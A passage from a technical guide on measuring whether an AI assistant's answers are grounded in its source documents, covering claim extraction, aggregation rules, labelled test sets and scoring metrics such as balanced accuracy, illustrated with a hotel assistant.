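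Splitting can also strip a condition from a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An older extractor turns this into the claim "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the date and the exclusion in separate claims.

In the hotel example, dropping a condition can cause either kind of mistake. If the extractor shortens "You can cancel free until Thursday evening" to "You can cancel free", an ungrounded claim becomes grounded. "Late check-out costs €20 for members" is grounded, but without "for members" it conflicts with the €35 that other guests pay.

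Recent measurements suggest that most extracted claims are faithful to their source, though error rates differ widely between methods. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the source sentence and its context supported 99% of the claims extracted by Claimify and VeriScore, 96.6% of those extracted by SAFE and 89.1% of those extracted by DnD. Liu and colleagues compared three extractors and found error rates below 1% for all of them on biographies. On a more varied set of topics, the rates ranged from about 1.5% to 9.4%, depending on the extractor and the model that judged the claims.

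Metropolitansky and Larson also measured whether missing context matters in practice. They checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible, and searched the web for evidence each time. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. The rate would probably be lower for a hotel assistant with a fixed set of documents, because some of the verdicts differed when searching for the vaguer claim returned different pages.

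Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This is useful in any extractor because reviewers can see whether a flag concerns the assistant's words or the extractor's additions. References that reach back several turns in a conversation are harder to resolve than the ones in these examples.

### Does splitting or rewriting make checkers more accurate?

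*MiniCheck* tested both steps on its benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets, where most claims are single sentences. In the splitting test, a model divided each claim into atomic facts, typically two to four, and the claim counted as supported only if every fact did. In the rewriting test, GPT-4 rewrote the claims to make sense on their own in the seven datasets where sentences depend on their context. The table gives the change in average balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for GPT-4, three versions of MiniCheck and four older specialised checkers.

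| Checker | Splitting into atomic facts | Decontextualising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| AlignScore | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| QAFactEval | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| SummaC-CV | −3.3 | −1.3 |

Splitting helped some checkers and hurt others, and it took two to four times as much time and money, depending on the dataset. The cost of running GPT-4 on the whole benchmark rose from $107 to $212. *MiniCheck* concludes that developers shouldn't split claims until splitting clearly improves accuracy.

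Splitting did have larger effects on some datasets than the averages suggest. It raised GPT-4's score by 5.6 points on a dataset of answers from AI search engines, but lowered it by 2.8 points on claims from Wikipedia. A developer with unusual material may therefore want to repeat the test on that material.

Decontextualising helped none of the eight checkers on average, though it altered between 11% and 57% of claims, depending on the dataset. It also raised the cost of running GPT-4 to $161. *MiniCheck* suggests that models can infer what a sentence refers to, especially when the document they are given is about the same thing. For example, "Breakfast is included" is vague on its own, but a checker given one hotel's documents can easily tell from them which hotel it means.

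*MiniCheck* still predicts that decontextualisation will matter when a system has to search for its evidence, because a search for "Breakfast is included" could return any hotel's page. Gunjal and Durrett's results for shared names fit this explanation, since several people's pages were available and a bare name didn't identify which one to use. *MiniCheck* also predicts that the step will become more necessary as models write more complex answers that depend more on context.

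Later results on splitting mostly agree with those of *MiniCheck*. Liu and colleagues compared direct checking with three methods that split claims first, using short claims that came with their evidence. With their largest model, direct checking scored 86.2 on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), and the splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. With a smaller model, direct checking led by at least four points. Their own splitting method scored lower mainly because it rejected supported claims, since one rejected part was enough to fail the whole claim. A review of 50 errors also found that some human labels were flawed or ambiguous, so part of the gap may not be real.

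*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain when splitting is worthwhile. On one dataset, splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points when each part of a claim came with its own matching evidence. When the same evidence was repeated for every part, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points on another. A hotel assistant's checker is closer to the repeated-evidence case, because all the claims share one set of documents.

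When splitting is needed, smaller pieces aren't necessarily better. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a small model to split claims in a way that helps the checker. The model produced about 8 pieces on average and led to an F1 of 71.8, while FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, produced 23 and led to an F1 of 65.5.

If a system already has its evidence, the best reason to split an answer is to find out which part is wrong. The system could save most of the computation by checking whole sentences, alongside the question and the preceding text, and splitting only the sentences that the checker flags. However, this wouldn't catch errors that the sentence-level check had missed.

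### Combining the verdicts

The simplest rule is to fail an answer if any claim in it fails, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* does. *EvoTrustRAG* counts unsupported answers the same way. The rule suits legal or medical advice, where one invented detail can do harm, but the more claims an answer contains, the more likely the checker is to reject one by mistake and fail the whole answer.

Suppose a checker passes 95% of grounded claims, and an answer contains ten claims that are all grounded. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the checker wrongly flags about 40% of such answers. In general, the chance of wrongly flagging a fully grounded answer is 1 − pⁿ, where p is the share of grounded claims that pass and n is the number of claims in the answer.

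| Grounded claims in the answer | Wrongly flagged if 95% of grounded claims pass | Wrongly flagged if 99% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

If one failed claim is enough to flag an answer, the checker would have to pass about 99.5% of grounded claims to wrongly flag only 5% of grounded ten-claim answers. This rule also penalises long answers, so a model that writes more can look less reliable even if its claims are as well supported as those of a model that writes less.

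Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a tool result is missing from the evidence, for example, every claim based on it may fail together. With a 5% error rate per claim, the share of ten-claim answers with at least one error could be between 5%, if the errors always fall in the same answers, and 50%, if no answer has more than one. A developer can measure this share directly by running the checker on complete answers that people have found to be grounded.

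False alarms can also make a checker look better than it is at catching bad answers. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, one of them invented, and the checker catches 80% of invented claims. It will flag about 87% of these answers, because it sometimes misses the invented claim but wrongly flags one of the other nine. A developer who looks only at the answer's label would count that as a success, even though the checker highlighted the wrong sentence.

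A more lenient rule flags an answer only if at least two claims fail. For an answer with ten grounded claims, this cuts the false alarm rate from 40% to about 9%, but the hotel reply should then pass, because only one of its claims is invented. Majority voting is worse because it lets supported claims outvote a contradicted one, which is the problem *CREDENCE* set out to solve by splitting. Its paper is inconsistent about which rule it uses, describing a majority vote in one place and, in another, a rule that fails the whole if any part is refuted.

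A second check on flagged claims is more promising. If a claim fails only when two independent checkers both flag it, and each passes 95% of grounded claims, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten grounded claims falls to about 2.5%. But requiring both flags also lets more invented claims through. If each checker catches 80% of them, both catch only 64%. Two checkers that use the same model with different prompts would probably make many of the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less.

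Another option is to report the share of claims that pass, which is 1/2 for the hotel reply. Fan and colleagues instead report the share that fail, out of all the claims they could verify. A share keeps more information than a single pass or fail, and one false alarm among ten claims lowers an answer's score by only a tenth, so it is a good choice for comparing models.

However, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the share of supported claims depends on how the extractor divides the answer. If one extractor splits the hotel deadline into "the guest can cancel free", "the deadline is on Wednesday 6 May" and "the deadline is at 15:00", the reply's score rises from 1/2 to 3/4 with no change to its text. So two models' scores are comparable only if the same extractor, with the same prompt, processed both sets of answers.

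Liu and colleagues refine the share by giving partial credit within a claim. They count the core statement and each condition as separate units, so the sentence about France's population has three. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3 instead of 0. On 157 biographies, this scoring came closer to human scores than marking each claim right or wrong. It would suit comparing models better than filtering live answers, because a mostly correct claim is of little use to a guest if it gives the wrong cancellation deadline.

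Weighting claims by importance deals with that problem more directly. The hotel might give the deadline a weight of 3 and breakfast a weight of 1, so the reply would score 3/4, and a reply with the wrong deadline and a correct remark about breakfast would score 1/4. But setting the weights requires a judgement about harm, and the average can still be high when an answer contains one serious error and many trivial truths. For a live assistant, it may be simpler to block any answer with a flagged claim about prices, deadlines or refunds, and only record other flagged claims for review.

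## Building a labelled test set

To measure how often a checker is wrong, a developer needs answers that people have labelled grounded or ungrounded. Several public sets exist, but they use other organisations' documents and different rules about evidence, so an operator such as the hotel will usually want a few hundred labelled claims of its own.

### Collecting and labelling answers

In *RAGTruth*, one of the largest efforts of this kind, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 2,965 inputs: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, database records about restaurants and bars for a model to describe, and news articles to summarise. Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, responded to every input, giving 17,790 answers. Using several models is sensible because they make different mistakes. The hotel could take answers from its stored conversations and add some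 from any model it might switch to.

The developer also has to decide what to label, such as whole answers or passages within them. Niu and colleagues' annotators marked the exact words that the context didn't support. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses these marks to label whole answers, counting an answer as ungrounded if annotators marked anything in it. But people agree less on finer labels. Niu and colleagues report 91.8% agreement on whole answers and 78.8% on marked passages.

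*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts 159 ambiguous examples from existing test sets by cause, which provides a useful checklist of borderline cases for the written guideline. In 38% of cases, the document's evidence was incomplete or indirect, for example when it gave only part of a name that the claim gave in full. In 30%, the wording was vague or had more than one meaning. Another 20% depended on background knowledge, such as that H2O is water, and 10% on rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3.

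Extra tags can make a strict labelling guideline easier to relax later. Niu and colleagues labelled a claim ungrounded if it was missing from the context but possibly true, and also tagged it. They did the same where a model had read a blank database field as "no". A developer with a more lenient rule can find the tagged claims and relabel them without starting again.

Annotators should see exactly the evidence that the checker will receive. *MiniCheck* left the FActScore biographies out of its benchmark because their annotators might have searched different articles from the ones a model would retrieve. A label that is correct for the article the annotator read can be wrong for the one the model retrieves.

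Two people should label each item independently, and a third should settle disagreements. In a small test reported in *MiniCheck*, three researchers labelled 80 examples and then agreed on the right answers. On average, their individual labels had matched those answers only 85% to 88% of the time. They took about 100 seconds per example, while Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for harder ones. At those speeds, labelling 1,000 claims twice would take 56 to 133 hours and cost roughly $1,400 to $3,300 at the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid annotators with relevant degrees.

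Hiring cheaper annotators may not be worth the saving. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared two experts with crowd workers who needed only minimal qualifications. The crowd workers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07. The experts had a kappa of 0.49, even though they labelled only examples on which models had disputed the original label. Their kappa rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences, but 0.49 is the better guide to how clear the task is, because discussion is meant to produce agreement.

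Kappa is more informative than raw agreement when one label is rare. If two annotators each flag a random 5% of claims without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of the claims. Kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. The random annotators would score 0. Niu and colleagues' 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, assuming that each annotator flagged the same share of answers as the final labels do.

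Finally, the developer should set aside part of the data for choosing prompts and thresholds, and use the rest only for the final test. All answers to one question belong in the same part. Otherwise, the developer could tune and test a checker on the same document. Trautmann and colleagues split their legal data this way, which was especially important because many of their answers differ by only a few words.

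### Natural and inserted errors

Real mistakes are slow to collect, so some researchers generate them. Trautmann and colleagues started with 573 legal research queries and answers that legal professionals had verified, and told GPT-4o to change the answers subtly so that they departed from the source. The resulting set has 1,558 answers, about half of them grounded, and 7,984 sentences. The method takes little effort, and because the two answers in each pair are nearly identical, a checker can't succeed by judging only topic or style.

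These labels can be wrong because they come from the instruction, which the model may not have followed. For its training data, *MiniCheck* generated documents meant to leave out one of the two sentences needed to support a claim, but 53% of them still supported the claim and would have been wrongly labelled "ungrounded". *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to identify these documents and discarded them.

Inserted errors may also differ in kind from those models make. In *RAGTruth*, models added unsupported information much more often than they contradicted the context, especially when answering questions. In Trautmann and colleagues' development data, by contrast, the most common error by far was a misstated fact, date or detail. A checker that notices when "Wednesday" has become "Thursday" could still miss an added claim that the context doesn't support. *MiniCheck* offers some evidence that skill at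 detecting one kind of error doesn't carry over to others. A model trained on summaries with inserted errors did worse than chance on documents that lacked a necessary fact.

Inserted errors are often easier to catch, since a crude change can leave an obvious mismatch with the source. But subtle ones can still be hard to catch, and the best method on the legal test set classified only 77.5% of answers correctly.

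It seems best to use natural errors for the main score and inserted errors as a separate test of rare but serious mistakes. The hotel could write fifty answers with wrong cancellation deadlines and see how many the checker catches. If it mixed these with the real answers, the main score would depend on how many it wrote.

### Why ungrounded claims are usually the minority

Most of what a good model writes from a document is supported, but the share varies widely with the model and the task. On the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives rates of ungrounded answers from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Across all six models, 29.1% of answers to questions were ungrounded, compared with 68.6% of descriptions written from database records.

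The share of ungrounded examples also depends heavily on whether the unit is a whole answer or a single claim. In *RAGTruth*, 43.1% of whole answers are ungrounded. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) used a version divided into 16,311 claims, of which 1,266, or about 8%, are ungrounded. These figures are compatible, because if each claim has an 8% chance of being ungrounded, an answer with six claims has about a 39% chance of containing at least one that is.

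When ungrounded claims are rare, finding enough of them in a random sample takes a lot of labelling. If 5% of the hotel assistant's claims are ungrounded, annotators have to label about 2,000 claims to find 100 ungrounded ones. The usual solution is to over-sample ungrounded claims, for example by including answers from weaker models or by labelling more of the claims that an existing checker flags.

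Over-sampling ungrounded claims raises the share of a checker's flags that are correct. If the sampling is random within each class, it doesn't change the expected share of ungrounded claims the checker catches or the share of grounded claims it passes. Suppose a checker catches 80% of ungrounded claims and passes 90% of grounded ones. If half the claims in the test set are ungrounded, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of the claims are ungrounded, 30% of its flags are correct.

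If a checker is used to select the sample, the set will contain few of the errors that checker misses, so it will appear to catch nearly everything. A developer can correct for this bias by also labelling a random sample of unflagged claims and weighting each one by the number of unflagged claims it represents. The drawback of adding answers from weaker models is that their mistakes may not resemble those of the assistant in use.

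### The main public test sets

*MiniCheck*'s benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, is often used to compare checkers. It originally pooled ten datasets with human labels and excluded two others, HaluEval and SummEdits, because their errors were inserted. Later versions added *RAGTruth* as an eleventh. The table combines *MiniCheck*'s figures for the original test sets with Bergeron and colleagues' counts for *RAGTruth*.

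| Dataset | What the claims are | Test claims | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Very short news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Sentences summarising interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Sentences summarising council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their cited sources | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
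| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Rewritten atomic facts | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Sentences answering experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Sentences from long explanations | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Claims from answers, descriptions and summaries | 16,311 | 8% |

The high rates partly reflect how the datasets were built. Several had a "partially supported" label, which *MiniCheck* merged into "unsupported". LFQA includes answers that models wrote from randomly chosen documents. FactCheck-GPT pairs claims with evidence found after the model had answered, so its "ungrounded" labels don't mean the model ignored its documents.

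Claims also vary in length, averaging 58 words in AggreFact-CNN and 13 in FactCheck-GPT. *RAGTruth* has more test claims than the other ten datasets combined, but the benchmark's usual score is a simple average across datasets, so WiCE's 358 claims count as much as all of *RAGTruth*'s. A developer should look first at the datasets that resemble their own product. For a hotel assistant that answers from retrieved documents, those are probably *RAGTruth* and ClaimVerify.

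*RAGTruth* is also available separately, with its original marked passages. *LUMINA* (2025) gives the split as 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing. The six original models are from 2023 or earlier, and their mistakes may be cruder than those of current models. *LUMINA* also uses a later extension with answers from Llama 3, which is now old too.

For *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged the relevance of more than 35,000 passages retrieved for 2,366 questions, and wrote an answer to each question from the relevant ones. For 427 questions, the passages were inadequate and the right response was to say so. In a check of 300 of the written answers, 97% of the 2,340 claims were grounded. That leaves too few ungrounded claims to test a checker, but a developer could have models answer the questions and then label the claims in those answers.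 The passage labels would help, since they include "outdated", which describes the hotel's old cancellation rule.

Ivry and Nahum's grounding-benchmark, published by the company Qualifire, has four parts: general claims, logical reasoning in technical texts, prices and arithmetic, and times and dates. They argue that a pooled score can hide a specific weakness, and their results support this. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored between 84% and 93% on three parts but 46%, slightly worse than guessing, on prices and arithmetic, which would be a serious flaw in a hotel's checker. The paper doesn't give the number of items or the share that are ungrounded, so it is hard to say how precise the scores are. Ivry and Nahum also trained their own checker on synthetic data aimed at price and date errors, which may give it an advantage on this test.

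### Mistakes in the labels

Even carefully built test sets contain wrong labels. Godbole and Jia's *Verify with Caution* (2025) assumes that LLM-AggreFact's labels are accurate but notes that ambiguity could be a problem for its analysis. It suggests looking for doubtful labels where a strong checker disagrees with the human annotator.

Seo and colleagues checked the human labels on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four models labelled every example and gave their reasoning. Where a model's label differed from the human label and its reasoning passed three further model-based checks, two people reviewed the case. Of the 344 cases they reviewed, 117 (6.7% of all examples) had the wrong label, 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, and only 68 were clear mistakes by the model.

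The faults were unevenly distributed. After corrections and the removal of ambiguous cases, the number of claims labelled ungrounded fell from 47 to 21 in the sample from AggreFact-CNN, but only from 50 to 43 in the sample from RAGTruth.

Cleaning the data also changed the ranking of the checkers. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Every checker's score increased, but MiniCheck's increased by less than o1's. One reason for caution is that models selected the labels that people reviewed, so mistakes the models shared with the original annotators went unnoticed. This may favour checkers that reason like those four models, although Seo and colleagues left the models out of the ranking.

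Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% total to the full datasets. They had balanced the two labels and removed about 42% of the original examples because the claims were unclear on their own. Ambiguous examples are still worth keeping in a separate set, since a deployed checker will receive many of them.

Nahum and colleagues found even more errors in four older datasets from *TRUE*. In samples of 160 examples each, between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first of nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which counted as correct under the original labels.

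### How wrong labels limit a checker's score

A perfect checker is marked wrong on every mislabelled claim. Let a be the share of "ungrounded" labels that are wrong and b the share of "grounded" labels that are wrong. The perfect checker then flags 1 − a of the claims labelled ungrounded and passes 1 − b of those labelled grounded, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − (a + b)/2.

This limit can be low when ungrounded claims are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims are truly ungrounded, and annotators get 5% of each kind wrong. They label 76 of the ungrounded claims correctly, but they also label 46 of the 920 grounded claims as ungrounded. So 38% of the "ungrounded" labels are wrong, and a perfect checker's balanced accuracy is about 81%. With 500 claims of each kind and the same annotators, it would be 95%.

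Wrong labels also make checkers look more alike. If a checker's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', its measured balanced accuracy B′ depends on its true balanced accuracy B as follows:

B′ − 50% = (B − 50%) × (1 − a − b)

In the example with 80 ungrounded claims, the last factor is about 0.62, so a true gap of five points between two checkers shrinks to about three. A checker that has learned the annotators' habits can score above the limit, as DeBERTa-v3 may have done, but that wouldn't make it more useful to a guest.

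If you can't afford two annotators for every claim, the second should start with the claims the first labelled ungrounded. In the example, that means reading 122 claims instead of 1,000. If the second annotator also makes independent mistakes 5% of the time, and a claim stays "ungrounded" only when both agree, about two of the 46 wrong labels remain. The perfect checker's score then rises from 81% to about 98%. The real gain would be smaller, because two careful annotators are likely to be confused by the same claims.

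## Scoring a checker with balanced accuracy

Once people have labelled a test set, a developer can run a checker on it and compare the verdicts with the labels. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match. Because most claims are grounded, a checker can match most of the labels without catching a single ungrounded claim. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight.

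### Four counts

Each verdict belongs in one of four cells.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claim | Hit (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| Grounded claim | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of ungrounded claims that the checker flags, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of grounded claims that it passes, TN / (TN + FP). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

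Suppose the hotel has labelled 1,000 claims, and 50 of them are ungrounded, a base rate of 5%. A checker that passes every claim catches none of the 50, but it is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95%. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A checker that flags every claim also gets 50%, and one that flags claims at random gets 50% on average, whatever fraction it flags.

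A fairly good checker, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, makes 40 hits, 10 misses, 95 false alarms and 855 correct passes. Its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the useless checker's, but its balanced accuracy is 85%.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) interprets balanced accuracy, which it calls macro recall, as the chance that the checker correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. The same definition works for three or more labels, but guessing then scores lower than it does with two. A checker that distinguishes supported, contradicted and unmentioned claims would get 33% by guessing.

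A score far below 50% usually means that something has broken. Bergeron and colleagues report that a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 14.9% on RAGTruth. It seems more likely that the model often failed to return a usable verdict, and that the scoring counted each failure as an error, than that its verdicts were simply backwards. If they were backwards, reversing them would give 85.1%, better than the 84.0% scored by a specialised checker more than ten times its size. The same model scored 81.1% on REVEAL, where the documents average only about 100 words. Unusable outputs are worth reporting separately, since a better prompt may fix them.

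### From medical tests to grounding benchmarks

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) trace the idea behind balanced accuracy to an index that C. S. Peirce introduced in 1884 and W. J. Youden reintroduced in 1950. The index, now usually called Youden's J, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank checkers in the same order.

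Researchers had long used balanced accuracy, but Chicco and colleagues credit *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (Kay Brodersen and colleagues, 2010) with setting out its advantages over ordinary accuracy.

Balanced accuracy became a standard score for grounding checks largely through *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), which combined six datasets of machine-written summaries. Earlier work on these datasets had used incompatible measures, including correlation with human ratings and the ability to rank a good summary above a bad one. The work that introduced FactCC, one of the six datasets, had already used balanced accuracy alongside F1.

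Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries ranged from about 6% to 91% across datasets. A checker that flagged every summary as inconsistent would have an accuracy of 93% on Polytope and 9% on SummEval, but a balanced accuracy of 50% on both.

*MiniCheck* then adopted the metric for LLM-AggreFact, where the base rates vary just as widely. A checker that passed every claim would have an accuracy of 92% on RAGTruth and 23% on REVEAL. *SummaC* and *MiniCheck* treat "supported" as the positive class, the reverse of the convention here. This swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change their average.

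### Why it suits comparisons between models

Developers often use a checker to find out which of two models makes more unsupported claims, and Collot and colleagues base a more specific argument for balanced accuracy on this use.

Let x be the true share of a model's claims that are ungrounded. Let TPR be the checker's sensitivity and FPR its false alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity. The checker flags a share TPR of the ungrounded claims and a share FPR of the grounded ones, so the rate it measures is:

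y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

If a second model's true rate is higher by Δx, the measured rate rises by:

Δy = (TPR − FPR) · Δx

TPR − FPR is Youden's J. A checker therefore shrinks every true difference between models by a factor of J.

Suppose the hotel is choosing between two assistants, one with 5% of its claims ungrounded and the other with 10%. The checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a J of 0.7. It measures 13.5% for the better assistant and 17% for the worse one, so the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5. The assistants are in the right order, but both measured rates are much too high, which a developer can correct. The checker that passes everything has a J of 0 and measures 0% for both assistants.

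The argument depends on the checker having the same error rates for both models, and Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. For instance, some judges favour answers from their own model family. If the checker's false alarm rate were 10% for one assistant and 12% for another, and both really had 5% of their claims ungrounded, it would flag 13.5% and 15.4% of their claims. That false gap is more than half the size of the real one in the previous example. A single score from a mixed test set would not reveal the difference in error rates, so it is worth calculating sensitivity and specificity for each model separately when there are enough labels.

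Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. In every scenario, they created three judges, each with a sensitivity and false alarm rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They counted a judge as the best if it put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then scored the judges on a separate labelled set and recorded how often the highest-scoring judge was also the best one.

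| Metric used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Choosing a judge at random would succeed about a third of the time. Balanced accuracy's advantage over accuracy grew when violations were rare. When they made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set, the loss from choosing a judge by accuracy was more than twice what it was with a balanced set, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Extra labels helped every metric, but the benefit mostly levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

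The exact percentages probably don't apply to real choices. With uniform draws, half the simulated judges are worse than guessing, whereas a developer usually chooses between several decent checkers with similar scores. The paper also gives conflicting sample sizes for the table, with 200 answers per model and 800 labels in the main text but 2,000 of each in the appendix.

### Two judges and 1,000 labelled answers

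Collot and colleagues also compare two real judges on a private set of 1,000 answers, 83 of which were safety violations. The arithmetic is the same as for grounding checks.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 63 | 47 |
| Misses | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Correct passes | 784 | 848 |
| Sensitivity | 75.9% | 56.6% |
| Specificity | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
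| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Accuracy is misleading here because a judge that passed every answer would score 91.7%, higher than both.

Collot and colleagues call A the right choice, but that depends on how bad each kind of error is. A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. In balanced accuracy, each violation caught adds 1/83 to the sensitivity and each false alarm takes 1/917 from the specificity, so catching one violation makes up for about 11 false alarms. A therefore scores clearly higher. If a missed violation were only three times as bad as a false alarm, B would be the better filter.

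In balanced accuracy, the number of false alarms that offset one hit equals the number of grounded items divided by the number of ungrounded ones. This ratio is 19 to 1 when 5% of the items are ungrounded, and 1 to 1 in a balanced test set. Changing the mix of a test set changes the ratio, but each checker's expected score stays the same. Few developers choose this ratio deliberately, and it may not suit their product.

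Even for comparing models, a judge with a higher J isn't always more useful. Judge A's many false alarms add random noise to the rates it measures, which partly cancels the benefit of its larger J. If two models have true violation rates of 20% and 40%, Judge B needs about 23% more answers than A to separate them with the same confidence. But if the true rates are 2% and 4%, A needs about 7% more answers than B. The simulated models had violation rates of up to 50%, and the tests with rare violations made them rare only in the labelled set. The simulation may therefore overstate how useful balanced accuracy is for comparing models that rarely make mistakes.

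### F1, macro-F1 and correlation

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). This formula leaves out correct passes, so the score depends on which class the developer calls positive.

Another pair of judges from Collot and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The judges checked 1,000 responses for format errors, and 200 of them had errors. Judge A had 50 hits, 150 misses, 20 false alarms and 780 correct passes. Judge B had 40 hits, 160 misses, no false alarms and 800 correct passes.

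| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with "error" as the positive class | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| F1 with "no error" as the positive class | 0.902 | 0.909 |
| Balanced accuracy, either way | 61.3% | 60.0% |

Switching which class counts as positive more than doubles both F1 scores and reverses the ranking. An F1 score from a paper that treats "supported" as positive therefore can't be meaningfully compared with one from a paper that treats "ungrounded" as positive.

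F1 also changes with the base rate, as do most of the alternatives. The next table shows results for the hotel's checker, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on two test sets of 1,000 claims.

| Metric | 500 ungrounded | 50 ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.45 |
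| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with each class as positive. This makes it symmetric between the classes, but it still depends on the base rate. Opitz found that some papers use the same name for a different formula, which first averages precision and recall over the classes, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Only 10 of the 42 competition papers Opitz surveyed gave a formula for their metric.

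Chicco and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the true labels. Their main argument is that MCC is high only if the checker classifies most answers in each class correctly and most of its flags and most of its passes are right. Balanced accuracy can be high even when most flags are false alarms, as they are for the hotel's checker at a 5% base rate.

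This is a weakness for a live filter. But Chicco and colleagues concede that MCC may mean little if the test set's base rate is arbitrary, and it often is in grounding test sets because their makers over-sample ungrounded claims. So it seems better to choose a checker by balanced accuracy and work out separately how many of its flags will be correct in use.

### How precise the score is

The standard error of balanced accuracy is:

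SE = ½ · √( sens(1 − sens) / n₁ + spec(1 − spec) / n₂ )

Here n₁ is the number of ungrounded items and n₂ is the number of grounded ones. The 95% interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

For the hotel's checker on 50 ungrounded and 950 grounded claims, the interval is 85% ± 5.6 points. With 500 of each, it is ± 2.2 points. Both sets have 1,000 labels, but in the first, about 97% of the variance comes from the 50 ungrounded claims. Adding more grounded claims to the first set could narrow its interval to ± 5.5 points at best, while adding another 50 ungrounded ones would narrow it to ± 4.0.

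The comparison of two judges on safety violations is also uncertain by this formula. Judge A's balanced accuracy was 6.1 points higher than Judge B's, but there were only 83 violations. If the judges' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±7.2 points, so Judge B could have the higher true balanced accuracy.

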